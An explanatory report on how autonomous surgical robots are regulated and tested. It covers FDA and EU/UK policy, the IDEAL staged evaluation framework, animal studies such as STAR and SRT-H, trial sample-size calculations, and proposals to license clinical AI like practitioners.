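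Companies have a financial reason to prefer less prescriptive guidance, because they save money when regulators ask for fewer tests. They still have a point about risk, since a robot that holds a camera shouldn't need the same evidence as one that cuts beside a major artery. For autonomous systems, though, less prescriptive guidance could let each company choose the tests on which its robot does well, and hospitals would struggle to compare the results.

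The FDA took up autonomy separately, at a public workshop on 2 and 3 December 2026. In its announcement, *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026), the agency invited manufacturers, clinicians, patients and the public to describe their experience and views. The topics included terminology, technical considerations, benefits and risks, and future policy, according to Medmarc. RAPS reports from the workshop that developments "in multiple fields" have accelerated the robots' autonomous capabilities. The FDA has not yet told manufacturers what evidence an autonomous surgical system would need.

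Agler's August talk gives a better idea of what worries the agency. She warned that a robot may make a mistake before anyone can interrupt it, and that it may fail to adapt to unusual anatomy or a sudden change in the patient. Clinicians may defer to the machine even when it is wrong (automation bias). They may also lose track of what is happening because they have so little to do. Or they may distrust the robot and refuse its help, so patients don't benefit from it.

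Several of these dangers arise from the way people and robots work together, so testing the robot alone would miss them. Among other remedies, Agler suggests human factors testing, in which typical users work with the device under realistic conditions while observers look for errors. For an autonomous robot, testers might make the software misidentify a duct in a simulated operation and measure how many surgeons notice before the robot cuts it. A maker that measured only the robot's success rate, say 95%, and the success rate of surgeons operating by hand would not know how often surgeons catch the robot's errors in the other 5% of cases.

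Makers of surgical robots may wait some time for rules. Nick Paul Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA hopes to finish its guidance on surgical robots, and its guidance on AI-enabled devices, by the end of September 2027. The agency drafted the AI-enabled device guidance in January 2025. A year before the current plan, it had listed that guidance among documents it would complete only if resources allowed, according to MedTech Dive. The one new draft among the top priorities for 2027 concerns generative AI, not autonomous robots.

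### Software that changes after approval

Software updates made after FDA review can improve a surgical robot but may also introduce new faults. Ordinarily, the maker of a cleared device must file a new 510(k) if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The maker initially decides whether a change meets that test, and keeps a record of smaller changes. These rules are manageable for a machine that changes every few years, but poorly suited to AI that engineers could retrain every month.

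Congress created an alternative in 2022, the predetermined change control plan. The maker submits the plan with its application, and the FDA reviews the future changes along with the device. A plan has three parts:

1. a description of the changes that the maker expects to make;
2. the method for developing and testing each change, including the results it must achieve before release;
3. an assessment of the benefits and risks, and how the maker will control the risks.

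A company might plan to retrain the software that recognises bile ducts as it collects more surgical video. The plan could require the new version to find the ducts at least as accurately as the old one on a fixed set of recordings, both overall and in inflamed gallbladders. If the new version passed, the company could install it without applying to the regulator again. The plan wouldn't cover a version that failed, or a change that also had the robot start operating on the liver. A plan has to keep the device within its intended use, so a company can't use one to turn a camera holder into a robot that operates.

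The plan is only as good as the tests in it. Video recordings can show that software labels a duct correctly, but the result that matters to patients is how often the robot injures one, and such injuries are too rare to measure before every update. Suppose that an update doubles the injury rate from 0.2% to 0.4%. With a 5% significance level and 80% power, the usual formula gives the number of operations needed with each version:

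*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.002 × 0.998 + 0.004 × 0.996] ÷ 0.002² ≈ 11,700

A company that updated its robot every few months could hardly run a trial of that size each time. The FDA would have to accept indirect evidence and rely on hospital reports to detect harmful updates.

Surgeons can change how they operate after a conference or a bad case without having to apply for permission. Stricter controls on a robot's learning are reasonable because a bad update can reach every copy of the robot within days.

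Lack of data makes the problem harder. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026), a review by surgeons and engineers, reports that many surgical AI models are built on dozens of cases, which is too few to expect them to work reliably elsewhere. The review calls for new regulation and trial methods, and singles out AI that continues to adapt as a difficulty. A maker with so few cases would also struggle to set aside enough to test each new version fairly.

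### The discussion paper on generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper about devices that use generative AI, which produces text, images or other open-ended output. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't change any policy. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA didn't address whether it would need new legal powers to carry out the paper's ideas. The agency asked the public 26 questions and took comments until 19 October.

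The FDA proposes to grade the risk of a software function by how severe the harm would be if its output were wrong and by how independently it acts. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists four levels of independence, from lowest to highest: providing information that doesn't direct action, providing information that does, acting under supervision, and acting fully autonomously.

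The two scales would distinguish between robots that a single level of autonomy groups together. Software that moves a camera acts by itself, but a mistake usually delays the surgeon by a few seconds. Software that shows the surgeon which duct to cut takes no action, yet an error could injure the patient for life. A robot that identifies the duct and cuts it would score high on both scales, and the FDA would want the strongest evidence for it.

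Supervision is harder to grade than the scheme allows for. The scheme treats a function as less independent if somebody supervises it, but supervision reduces the risk only if the supervisor has time to notice a mistake and stop it. A robot that pauses before each cut and one that finishes in half a second could both count as "under supervision", even though the second leaves the supervisor almost no time to step in.

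The paper mostly concerns software that gives advice, but it could apply to future surgical robots because researchers increasingly build robots on models that take in video and language and produce movements. The FDA also asked about agentic systems, which carry out several steps by themselves and give people fewer chances to review what they do.

The agency suggests that evidence gathered before sale combine benchmark tests with confirmation in clinical settings. One method is shadow deployment, in which the software runs during real care but can't affect it. A surgical robot's software could record what it would have done next at each point in thousands of operations, and researchers could compare its choices with the surgeons'. The patients would face no added risk. But the comparison wouldn't show how the software responds to the consequences of its own mistakes, because the surgeon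 would make every move.

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Patients would get useful devices sooner, but the first patients would be part of the test. *Regulating a Moving Target*, written by lawyers for FDA Law Blog, expresses doubt that the agency would do this. Existing guidance already allows a similar exchange when questions about effectiveness remain, but in the lawyers' experience the FDA has been reluctant to make it. That reluctance seems wise for surgery. Monitoring can lead a hospital to stop using bad diagnostic software before it does much harm, but it can't undo a surgical injury such as a damaged bile duct.

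A maker may not control all of its robot's software. Many companies build on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model from another developer, who may change it without asking them. A company selling a surgical robot would be unwise to use a model that someone else can change in this way. The FDA is considering a voluntary scheme in which the model's developer would give the agency confidential information about it. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), filing the information wouldn't amount to authorisation, and the device company would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness itself.

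### Technical standards

Regulators rely partly on technical standards written by committees of engineers, clinicians and officials. A maker that follows a standard can cite this as evidence in its application. These are the main standards for surgical robots.

| Standard | What it covers |
|---|---|
| IEC 60601-1 | Basic safety of electrical medical equipment, such as protection against shock, overheating and moving parts |
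| IEC 80601-2-77 | Additional safety and performance requirements for robotically assisted surgical equipment |
| ASTM F2554 | How accurately a computer-assisted surgical system locates points on a test object |
| IEC 62304 | How the maker develops, tests and maintains software |
| IEC 62366-1 | Whether the maker has found and reduced errors that users are likely to make |
| ISO 14971 | How the maker identifies, reduces and monitors risks |

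Some of these standards include tests that a robot can pass or fail. In the accuracy test, for instance, an engineer compares the positions the system reports with known positions on a test object. Other standards cover the company's working methods, but a company can follow every step of a good process and still produce software that misreads rare anatomy.

None of the standards in the table sets a pass mark for surgical judgement. IEC TR 60601-4-1, the technical report from which Nagy and Haidegger took their four functions, helps makers describe how autonomous a device is and think through the risks, but it doesn't specify how often a robot must choose the right place to cut. Accuracy measured on a rigid block is a better guide to bone surgery than to surgery on an intestine, because the intestine moves when the instrument touches it.

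### Europe and Britain

Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, the maker of a surgical robot applies to a notified body rather than to a single EU agency. Notified bodies are organisations that national governments have authorised to assess devices. The notified body examines the maker's quality system, technical documents and clinical evaluation. If it is satisfied, the maker can put a CE mark on the robot and sell it throughout the EU.

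In the EU, surgical robots usually fall in class IIb, the second-highest risk class, but one classification rule could move some autonomous robots up to class III. The rule applies to treatment devices, such as automatic defibrillators, whose built-in diagnostic function largely determines how they manage the patient. A robot that examined tissue and then decided what to remove would seem to fit the rule, but one that followed a surgeon's plan probably wouldn't. The EU classification would therefore depend at least partly on who makes the decision, whereas the FDA would have to reach a similar result case by case.

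The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is used in a device that needs a notified body's assessment, and adds requirements for it. The maker must manage risks, use suitable training data, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to interpret the system's output, resist automation bias and stop the system. A level 5 robot that worked with nobody watching would have trouble meeting these requirements.

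These duties were due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but amendments in 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028. The European Commission had also proposed in December 2025 to regulate medical AI mainly through the device rules, so that makers wouldn't face overlapping requirements. The AI Act excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so an older bone-milling robot might not be covered even though it cuts by itself, while a camera holder that uses machine learning might be.

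Britain has its own regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), but still accepts many devices with a CE mark, and the MHRA has proposed to accept them indefinitely. It also plans a quicker route for devices that trusted foreign regulators, including the FDA, have already authorised. In its AI Airlock programme, companies and officials work out how to test difficult AI products before the companies apply for approval. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to recommend new rules for AI in healthcare.

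Relying on foreign decisions saves a small regulator from repeating work and could bring good devices to British patients earlier. It helps less with autonomous surgery, because the FDA hasn't yet decided what such a robot's maker must prove. British hospitals might have to judge for themselves whether an American clearance covers the decisions the robot would make on their patients.

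## Testing in stages, from the bench to large trials

The FDA has not yet said what evidence an autonomous surgical robot needs, but surgeons have had a plan for testing new operations since 2009. It starts in the laboratory, then moves to a handful of patients, and then to randomised trials and long-term records. A few single-purpose machines, such as the water jet that removes prostate tissue, have reached its later stages. Robots that clip, cut and stitch soft tissue by themselves have got no further than tests on very small numbers of living animals.

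### The IDEAL framework

The plan takes its name from its stages: Idea, Development, Exploration, Assessment and Long-term study. Researchers can't simply test operations the way they test drugs, because the result of an operation depends on who performs it. *Health technology assessment of surgical robots*, a 2025 review, adds that surgeons keep adjusting a new technique while they learn it. Surgeons and patients also often prefer one treatment too strongly to leave the choice to chance.

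At stage 1, surgeons try the technique on fewer than ten highly selected patients, according to *The IDEAL framework in neurosurgery*. They refine it on a few more at stage 2a. Device developers also use a stage 0, which covers all work before the first patient. IDEAL sets no pass marks, so the reasons to stop in this table follow from the question at each step.

| Step | IDEAL stage | Question | Good reason to stop |
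|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation and bench models | 0 | Does the robot work under known conditions? | Small changes in lighting or position defeat it |
| Animal tissue outside the body | 0 | Can it handle real tissue, which varies and tears? | It damages nearby tissue or can't recover from small mistakes |
| Living animals | 0 | Can it cope with breathing and bleeding, and does the animal heal? | Wounds leak, or people have to step in often |
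| First patients, closely supervised | 1 and 2a | Is it safe enough in people to continue? | It causes a serious injury, or the surgeon takes over too late |
| Wider use in several hospitals | 2b | Do other teams get the same results, and with which patients? | Results differ widely between hospitals |
| Randomised trial | 3 | Is it at least as good as a surgeon? | One group of patients is clearly doing worse |
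| Long-term registry | 4 | Do rare or late harms appear? | Harm is more common than it was in the trial |

The IDEAL Robotics Colloquium, an international group, adapted the framework to surgical robots. According to the SAGES white paper *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, the group recommends testing a robot's AI separately before testing the whole machine on a simulator and then in people. With a gallbladder robot, for example, researchers could first measure how often the software finds the cystic duct in recorded video. If the complete robot later clipped the wrong duct, they could better judge whether the error came from its vision or its movements. According to the 2024 review *Upcoming multi-visceral robotic surgery systems*, the framework also calls for developers to document every change to the device. Researchers need this record to tell which version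 produced which results.

Studies of the first patients should follow DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline that Vasey and colleagues published in 2022 for early clinical studies of AI that helps clinicians make decisions. Researchers who follow it report which version of the software they used, how they prepared its users, whether the users followed its advice, what errors occurred and what changed during the study. This can't prevent a bad study, but it helps readers recognise one. Because DECIDE-AI is meant for software that advises a clinician, who then decides what to do, researchers studying an autonomous robot would also have to report every time the surgeon took over, why, and how many seconds the surgeon had to do so.

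*From scanner to scalpel*, a September 2026 article that adapts IDEAL to medical AI, warns against judging an AI system's maturity by the amount of data behind it, because software can learn from millions of old records and still have no evidence from live use. It recommends basing the stage on factors such as the risk, the variety of hospitals and the precision of the results, and sets no fixed number of patients.

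### Stitching the bowel in pigs

In the most cited experiment on living animals, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) stitched together two cut ends of bowel, a join called an anastomosis. A leak lets gut contents into the abdomen and can kill the patient, so evenly spaced stitches matter.

*Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2022) describes how a robot stitches bowel. The researchers put fluorescent markers on the tissue, and the robot tracks them with a camera. It waits for the pause between breaths, when the bowel is still, and draws up two plans for the stitches. A human operator picks one. The robot then places the stitches one at a time, and if the tissue has shifted by more than 3 mm, it prompts the operator to start a new plan. When a stitch misses, the operator corrects the position and the robot tries again.

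Saeidi and colleagues first compared STAR with surgeons on synthetic bowel that moved as if the patient were breathing. They then used STAR on four live pigs, and a surgeon stitched a fifth for comparison.

| | STAR | Surgeon with keyhole instruments | Surgeon with a da Vinci |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Synthetic bowel:** number of joins | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Extra attempts per stitch | 0.17 | 1.03 | 0.44 |
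| Variation in stitch spacing | 26% | 45% | 41% |
| Average time | 55 minutes | 51 minutes | 32 minutes |
| **Live pigs:** number of joins | 4 | 1 | None |
| Extra attempts per stitch | 0.34 | 0.43 | None |
| Average time | 62 minutes | 26 minutes | None |

On synthetic bowel, STAR was slower than the da Vinci but clearly more consistent than the surgeons. It placed 83% of its stitches correctly at the first attempt there, but 66% in pigs, where tissue swelled, gas leaked from the abdomen and the instrument bent. People also did more of the work in the pigs because, for safety, the operator had to approve each firing of the needle and fine-tune the robot's position before the first stitch.

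A week later the researchers removed the joins and raised the pressure inside each one until it leaked, up to a maximum of 1.2 psi. The surgeon's join and two of STAR's held at 1.2 psi, but STAR's other two leaked at 0.23 and 0.12 psi. Saeidi and colleagues conclude that STAR could match expert surgeons on leaks, which is generous when half its joins failed at less than a fifth of the pressure the surgeon's withstood. They had a good reason for using only one comparison animal, to limit the number of pigs, but one animal can't show that two methods are equal.

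Later accounts have made the result sound stronger than it was. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, a review from August 2026, calls STAR the most advanced preclinical example and says it stitched more consistently than expert surgeons in the four pigs, but the comparison with several surgeons was done on synthetic bowel.

### Eight gallbladders outside the body

The SRT-H robot at Johns Hopkins learned from examples, whereas STAR follows plans that engineers programmed it to calculate. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of two AI models. One processes the camera images and produces an instruction in words, such as to move the left gripper closer. The other turns that instruction into movements of the robot's arms.

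The examples came from 34 pig gallbladders outside the body. *ImitateCholec*, which describes the published data, reports more than 18,000 demonstrations lasting about 20 hours, divided into 17 tasks. In some demonstrations, the demonstrator deliberately put the robot in a bad position, for instance by missing a grasp, and then showed it how to recover. These proved useful when the robot was tested on eight gallbladders it had not seen before. It clipped and cut the duct and artery every time, correcting itself about six times per operation according to ZME Science's *AI-Powered Surgical Robot Performed a Full Operation With Zero Help From Humans*. The project's web page, *SRT-H* (2025), shows the robot correcting itself when it was about to clip the duct and artery together. The robot took longer than a human surgeon, with comparable results, according to Electronics360.

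Both claims in the ZME headline are wrong. *Doctors at Stanford, Johns Hopkins and Optosurgical Operate on Animal Organs* reports that people loaded the clips and changed the instruments. The robot performed only the clipping and cutting. It didn't have to get the critical view of safety first, so the experiment left out much of the work that keeps surgeons from cutting the wrong duct. The tissue didn't breathe or bleed, though the researchers tried red dye as a substitute for blood.

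A robot that succeeds in 100% of eight attempts could still have a substantial failure rate. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of eight successes in a row is (1 − *p*)⁸, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 31%. The experiment therefore rules out a failure rate above about 31% with 95% confidence, but a robot that failed one time in five would still have a 17% chance of succeeding all eight times.

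According to the project's web page, high reliability is harder to reach in long operations because every task has to succeed. If a robot completed each of 17 tasks 99% of the time, and failures were independent, it would finish only 84% of operations without a failure (0.99¹⁷). To fail in no more than 0.3% of operations, it could fail only about once in 5,700 tasks. Hardly any robot will be that reliable on its first attempt at each task, so the ability to notice and correct mistakes matters a great deal.

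### Removing the appendix from live rabbits

In September 2026, Yee, Oh and colleagues in Seoul reported a test of a surgical robot in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*. They attached sensors to ordinary keyhole instruments and recorded a surgeon's movements during operations on four live rabbits. They then trained software on 849 recordings, a little over two hours in all, and let it control two robot arms in four other live rabbits.

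In three of the four operations on rabbits, the robot gripped and lifted the appendix, brought up the second instrument and cut with an electric current. This took 15 to 34 seconds, during which the surgeon didn't touch the instruments. In the fourth, a safety limit stopped one arm during the handover, and the team finished the operation by hand. The team observed the rabbits for a week, and all four survived.

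The surgeon pressed a key to tell the robot when to move from one phase to the next, because the software meant to recognise the phase agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time. Yee and colleagues don't claim full autonomy, and level 2 seems a fair grade. They attribute the failed handover to the controller, not the learned software. This distinction helps engineers, but a patient would depend on both. With one failure in four attempts, the true failure rate could be as high as 75%.

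The study gives unusually good evidence of how well one stage predicts the next. The team compared 31 designs in a simulator and found that a common shortcut, checking how closely software reproduces a surgeon's recorded movements, was misleading. As the researchers let more of the vision model adapt to their data, the match with the surgeon improved, but the share of simulated attempts in which the robot pushed dangerously hard rose from 6% to 69%. The design they chose pushed dangerously hard in three of 16 simulated attempts, but never on a dead or live rabbit. Practice on dead tissue made almost no difference once the software had all the recordings from live animals.

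These results are a reason not to skip stages, since the simulator made force look like a bigger problem than it was and the recordings overstated safety. They are also a reason not to rely heavily on shadow deployment, which likewise compares software with surgeons.

Other recent work is at earlier stages or covers smaller tasks. In *ArthroCut* (2026), Lu, Zhang and colleagues trained a model on 21 patients' knee replacements and tested it on an artificial knee, where it averaged 86% success over the six standard cuts in seven trials. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026) found only three earlier studies in which robots autonomously removed tumour-like lumps, none of which included the hardest part, cutting underneath the tumour. Yee and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which a robot held back tissue, picked up gauze and placed clips in a live animal.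 In *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026), teleoperated humanoid robots exposed the critical view of safety in two live pigs.

### Machines that have reached patients

Monogram's knee-cutting robot is further along in testing. In April 2025, India's drug and device regulator allowed the company to import the robot for a trial of 102 knee replacements, according to BONEZONE's *Monogram Marks First Autonomous Saw-Based Robotic Knee Replacement*. The trial covers several hospitals, which would place it between stages 2a and 2b.

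If none of the 102 operations caused a particular injury, its true rate could still be almost 3%. Three months of follow-up is long enough to find most early infections and fractures, but patients expect an artificial knee to last 15 years or more, and a badly placed one may take years to loosen. The company's announcement didn't mention a comparison group. ORTHOWORLD's *Zimmer Biomet Adds to String of Enabling Technology Deals* reports that the autonomous version should go on sale in late 2027 or early 2028, which could be before anyone knows how well the first patients' knees last.

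AquaBeam, the prostate water jet, shows that such machines can be tested in randomised trials. *WATER* (Gilling et al., 2018) randomly assigned 181 men to the water jet or to the standard operation, in which a surgeon cuts the tissue away with an electric loop. Symptoms improved about equally in both groups after six months, and fewer men had complications with the water jet. A trial this small was informative because every patient had symptoms to measure, but it was far too small to compare rates of an injury that affects three patients in 1,000.

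Teleoperated robots have also made uneven progress. *Evaluation status of current and emerging minimally invasive robotic surgical platforms* found that most had reached only stage 2b of evaluation and that only Intuitive's had gone through every stage. Surgeons first used Versius on patients in 2019, for example, and *A registry-based modified IDEAL stage 2b evaluation of urological procedures* later used a registry to follow its results in urology. Even a robot that has gone through every stage needs separate evidence for each kind of operation, because a trial of the da Vinci in prostate surgery reveals little about how it does in breast surgery.

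### The first patients

It is hard to say what the first person whose gallbladder a robot removes by itself would gain, since surgeons already do the operation well. The first patients would take an uncertain risk mainly for the benefit of later ones, as healthy volunteers do in early drug trials. Unlike those volunteers, these patients are ill and may find it hard to refuse their own surgeon.

The case for testing a robot on patients is stronger where the alternative is no treatment. Most Americans who need a thrombectomy for a stroke don't get one, so a robot that was worse than a specialist could still save lives in a town that has no specialist. But a stroke patient may be unable to speak or understand a consent form, and more brain tissue dies with every minute of discussion. Starting in hospitals where a specialist is standing by would be safer, but the specialist could treat those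 patients instead. The fairest compromise is probably to start beside a specialist, with patients who can consent, and move to remote hospitals only once the results are good.

In the first operations, the robot could place the clips and then wait for the surgeon to check them before it cuts, because a surgeon can remove a misplaced clip but can't undo a cut through the wrong duct. The surgeon must also be able to finish without the robot, including by open surgery. *Robotic Cholecystectomy*, a September 2026 review, reports that changing to open surgery is becoming less common and that some surgeons worry about trainees losing keyhole skills. Hospitals therefore shouldn't assume that every supervisor can finish without the robot.

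Researchers should leave time between patients. In a London drug trial in 2006, six volunteers received an antibody called TGN1412 within a couple of hours of each other, and all six became critically ill. Doctors might have spared five of them by waiting to see how the first reacted. A bile leak may take days to appear, so a team that treated four patients in a day could repeat a mistake three times before learning of it.

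The criteria for ending the trial should also be clear in advance. If surgeons injure the bile duct in 0.3% of operations, an equally safe robot would have about a 6% chance of causing at least one such injury in its first 20 patients. A single injury would therefore be enough reason to pause and investigate. People who don't work for the manufacturer should make that decision, because a company that has spent years on a robot will find it easy to believe that the patient's anatomy was to blame.

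Supervision makes the robot look safer than it is in early trials. If a surgeon stops the robot five times in 50 operations and no patient is injured, the robot and surgeon together appear fairly safe, but researchers can't tell from this what would have happened without the surgeon. They need to count each takeover as a possible injury and have independent surgeons review the video to judge what the robot was about to do.

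### How many operations it takes

Any calculation for a gallbladder robot starts from how often surgeons injure the bile duct, and that rate depends on what counts as an injury. In *Comparative Safety of Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, Kalata and colleagues (2023) studied about a million US Medicare patients. They found injuries serious enough to need surgical reconstruction after 0.2% of ordinary keyhole operations and 0.7% of those with a teleoperated robot. Törnqvist and colleagues (2012) also counted minor injuries and found a rate of 1.5% in a Swedish registry. A rate of 0.3% is a reasonable assumption for serious injuries during keyhole surgery.

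The simplest goal is to show that a robot's injury rate is below 0.3%. The reasoning is the same as for the eight gallbladders. If the true rate were 0.3%, the chance of *n* operations in a row without an injury would be 0.997ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 1,000. A robot that completed 1,000 operations without an injury would meet this goal. A robot that caused one injury would need about 1,580 operations to meet it, and one that caused two would need about 2,100.

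A good robot could easily fail this test. If its true injury rate were 0.2%, the same as surgeons' in the Medicare study, it would have a 14% chance of completing 1,000 operations without an injury. A robot with half that rate would have a 37% chance. The test also lacks a comparison group, so a maker could pass it by choosing healthy patients with simple anatomy.

A non-inferiority trial avoids that problem. Researchers randomly assign patients to the robot or a surgeon and try to show that the robot isn't worse by more than a stated margin. If both have a true injury rate *p* and the margin is *d*, the number of patients needed in each group is roughly:

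*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

The 1.96 keeps the chance of wrongly passing a robot that is worse by the full margin to 2.5%. The 0.84 gives an equally safe robot an 80% chance of passing. The term 2*p*(1 − *p*) measures how much the difference between the groups varies by luck. With a rate of 0.3% and a margin of 0.3 percentage points:

*n* ≈ 7.84 × 2 × 0.003 × 0.997 ÷ 0.003² ≈ 5,200

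The trial would need about 10,400 patients in total. The margin affects this number most, because halving the margin makes the trial four times as large.

| Outcome | Rate with a surgeon | Margin, in percentage points | Patients in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious bile duct injury | 0.3% | 0.3 | 5,200 |
| Serious bile duct injury | 0.3% | 0.1 | 47,000 |
| Serious bile duct injury | 0.2% | 0.2 | 7,800 |
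| Any bile duct injury | 1.5% | 0.5 | 9,300 |
| Any serious complication, if 5% of patients have one | 5% | 2 | 1,900 |

A robot could pass the trial with 5,200 patients in each group and still injure almost twice as many people as a surgeon does, because the trial allows a margin of 0.3 points on an injury rate of 0.3%. Many patients would think that too lenient, but a margin of 0.1 points would require 94,000 patients in total. The trial could be much smaller if it counted all serious complications, but a robot could then offset some additional bile duct injuries by causing fewer infections.

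There are enough patients for the 10,400-patient trial. Surgeons in the United States remove about 700,000 gallbladders a year, which is more than 10,400 a week. The difficulties are paying for the trial and persuading patients and hospitals to take part.

### A trial that came too late

Surgeons began treating early cervical cancer by removing the womb through small cuts well before anyone had tested this in a large randomised trial. Patients lost less blood and went home sooner than after open surgery. In a study by Melamed and colleagues, about half of the American women who had the operation between 2010 and 2013 had it this way, either by keyhole surgery or with a teleoperated robot.

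The LACC trial, reported by Ramirez and colleagues (2018) in *Minimally Invasive versus Abdominal Radical Hysterectomy for Cervical Cancer*, then randomly assigned 631 women at 33 hospitals around the world to minimally invasive or open surgery. The researchers expected to show that the newer, minimally invasive method was no worse, but the trial's safety committee stopped recruitment early. After 4.5 years, 86.0% of women who had minimally invasive surgery were alive and free of cancer, compared with 96.5% after open surgery. Nineteen women died in the minimally invasive group and three in the open surgery group.

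*Survival after Minimally Invasive Radical Hysterectomy for Early-Stage Cervical Cancer* (Melamed et al., 2018) found the same pattern in US records. Four-year mortality was 9.1% after minimally invasive surgery and 5.3% after open surgery. Survival among American patients had also begun to decline in 2006, when the newer method started to spread. Surgeons still argue about the cause. For example, the instrument that moves the womb or the gas that inflates the abdomen may spread cancer cells.

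The surgeons in the trial were experienced, and hospitals had to submit results from ten earlier operations and two unedited videos before they could take part. These checks can show that a surgeon performs an operation well, but not that the operation itself is a good one. Simulators and animal experiments probably wouldn't have revealed the problem either. The results in the first weeks looked excellent, and it took a randomised trial with years of follow-up to find the problem.

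The FDA may be allowing something similar with robotic mastectomy. The *Citizen Petition* (2026) against its clearance of the da Vinci for this operation says the agency had required Intuitive to run trials first, including a randomised comparison with open surgery. The agency then cleared the robot while that trial was still running, and the petitioners say it relied on bench tests, cadavers and short-term results. Women can now have the operation outside the trial, so they have less reason to join it and the company has less reason to finish it.

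### Whether surgeons meet the same standard

Makers of autonomous robots could fairly complain that surgeons' own new techniques rarely face trials like these. A surgeon who thinks of a better way to remove a gallbladder can often try it within weeks if the hospital agrees. Keyhole gallbladder removal became common around 1990 without large trials. More recently, hospitals adopted the teleoperated robot for the same operation without a large trial showing it was as safe, and the Medicare study found more than three times the rate of serious bile duct injury with the robot. That study wasn't randomised, so differences between the patients or surgeons may explain part of the gap.

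This history supports testing surgeons' techniques more thoroughly, but it is a poor argument for testing robots less. A surgeon trying a new technique can usually return to the old one if the new one goes badly, and supervisors have already judged how that surgeon handles surprises. Any early harm is also limited to that surgeon's own patients.

The usual reasons for not testing surgery the way drugs are tested are also weaker for an autonomous robot. If every robot runs the same software, results depend less on the individual surgeon, so a trial in one group of hospitals should better predict results in others. The maker would have to keep the software largely unchanged during the trial, which engineers will dislike. Some patients will also refuse to be randomly assigned to a robot or a surgeon. Those who agree may differ from those who refuse, but that is true of most surgical trials.

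Delay could also harm patients. If a robot halved a 0.3% injury rate, each year of waiting would mean about 1,050 avoidable bile duct injuries among 700,000 American patients. If it doubled the rate, using it for everyone for a year would cause 2,100 more injuries. Without a trial, nobody would know whether the robot was raising or lowering the rate, at least until registries had collected enough cases.

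Hospitals could reduce the delay by making the trial part of the robot's introduction. Once the early stages had gone well, the first hospitals to buy it could offer it only to patients who agreed to random assignment. Fifty hospitals that each enrolled 200 gallbladder patients a year would recruit 10,400 in just over a year.

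## Proposals to examine and license the machine like a clinician

Trials can show how often a surgical robot harms patients, but somebody still has to decide which operations it may do and who must supervise it, and withdraw permission if its results get worse. Licensing boards and hospitals make these decisions about surgeons. Since 2017, doctors, lawyers and engineers have proposed that these bodies, or new ones like them, do the same for machines. Nobody yet licenses a surgical robot this way, and the most detailed proposals are for software that diagnoses illness and recommends treatment.

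### The robotic surgeon and the nurse practitioner

Yang and colleagues raised the idea in the 2017 paper that set out the six levels of autonomy. A robot at level 5, and possibly at level 4, would be practising medicine, which the FDA doesn't regulate. They suggested that the FDA certify the safety of the robot's design and that the "medical establishment" license or certify the robot, as it does human surgeons. They didn't explain what the robot would have to do to pass, or which part of the medical establishment would judge it.

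The Regulatory Review's *Robotic Surgeries Need Regulatory Attention* describes a similar six-level proposal in which the hospital would license "each specific robot surgeon". The hospital could check how one robot performs with its own staff and patients, which is a different safeguard from a national board that could judge the software once for all copies.

*The oversight of autonomous artificial intelligence* looked for a model in nurse practitioners, who are nurses with advanced training that allows them to diagnose and prescribe. Some US states let them practise independently, and others require a doctor to collaborate with them or supervise them. Morrell, Shachar and Weiss (2022), in *The oversight of autonomous artificial intelligence*, proposed that the FDA assign each autonomous AI product to one of three similar arrangements:

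- **Independent.** The lowest-risk products work without a doctor, but only on the tasks and patients the FDA has allowed.
- **Collaborative.** A doctor writes a protocol stating which functions are switched on and how often to check them. For software that treats ear infections, the doctor might review every tenth prescription.
- **Supervisory.** A doctor approves every decision before it takes effect.

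Morrell and colleagues suggest that products for critical conditions could always require the supervisory arrangement. A surgeon would have to approve each of the robot's decisions, limiting the robot to about level 3. The collaborative arrangement would suit a more autonomous robot better, because a surgeon could let it place clips but switch off its ability to cut. The doctor would have to work at the same hospital, practise the same specialty and have training in overseeing the product.

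Comparing the machine to a clinician is useful for designing supervision but provides little evidence that the machine is safe. Morrell and colleagues cite a review that found independent nurse practitioners improved access to care without lowering its quality. Those nurses had clinical training and licences, so their results can't show that software would do as well.

### Two schemes for licensing clinical AI

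Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, took the comparison further by proposing a full licence. Dattani (2025), in *From Software to Practitioner*, summarises their three complaints about device review: it assumes software stays the same, has one narrow use and comes from one manufacturer. General-purpose AI models often break all three assumptions. A gallbladder robot would have a narrow use and usually one manufacturer, so the complaint about changing software is the most relevant to surgery.

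A table published by Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, sets out how the scheme would work:

1. The software takes "AI national board examinations" in the skills for which its developer wants a licence.
2. It completes a "residency", working under supervision at accredited health systems.
3. The licence states which functions it may perform, for which patients and with how much autonomy.
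4. Each hospital's AI committee grants local privileges within those limits, and can revoke them or switch the software off.
5. The developer reruns updated tests every year and reports clinical results.
6. A board investigates complaints. It can put the software on probation, order a correction, or suspend or revoke the licence.

The FDA could still assess products before sale, so developers wouldn't have to apply to 50 states, and state medical boards could handle discipline. The scheme also includes a public database of disciplined AI models. Patients could then learn more about a machine's record than about a surgeon's, since the National Practitioner Data Bank doesn't let them look up a named doctor.

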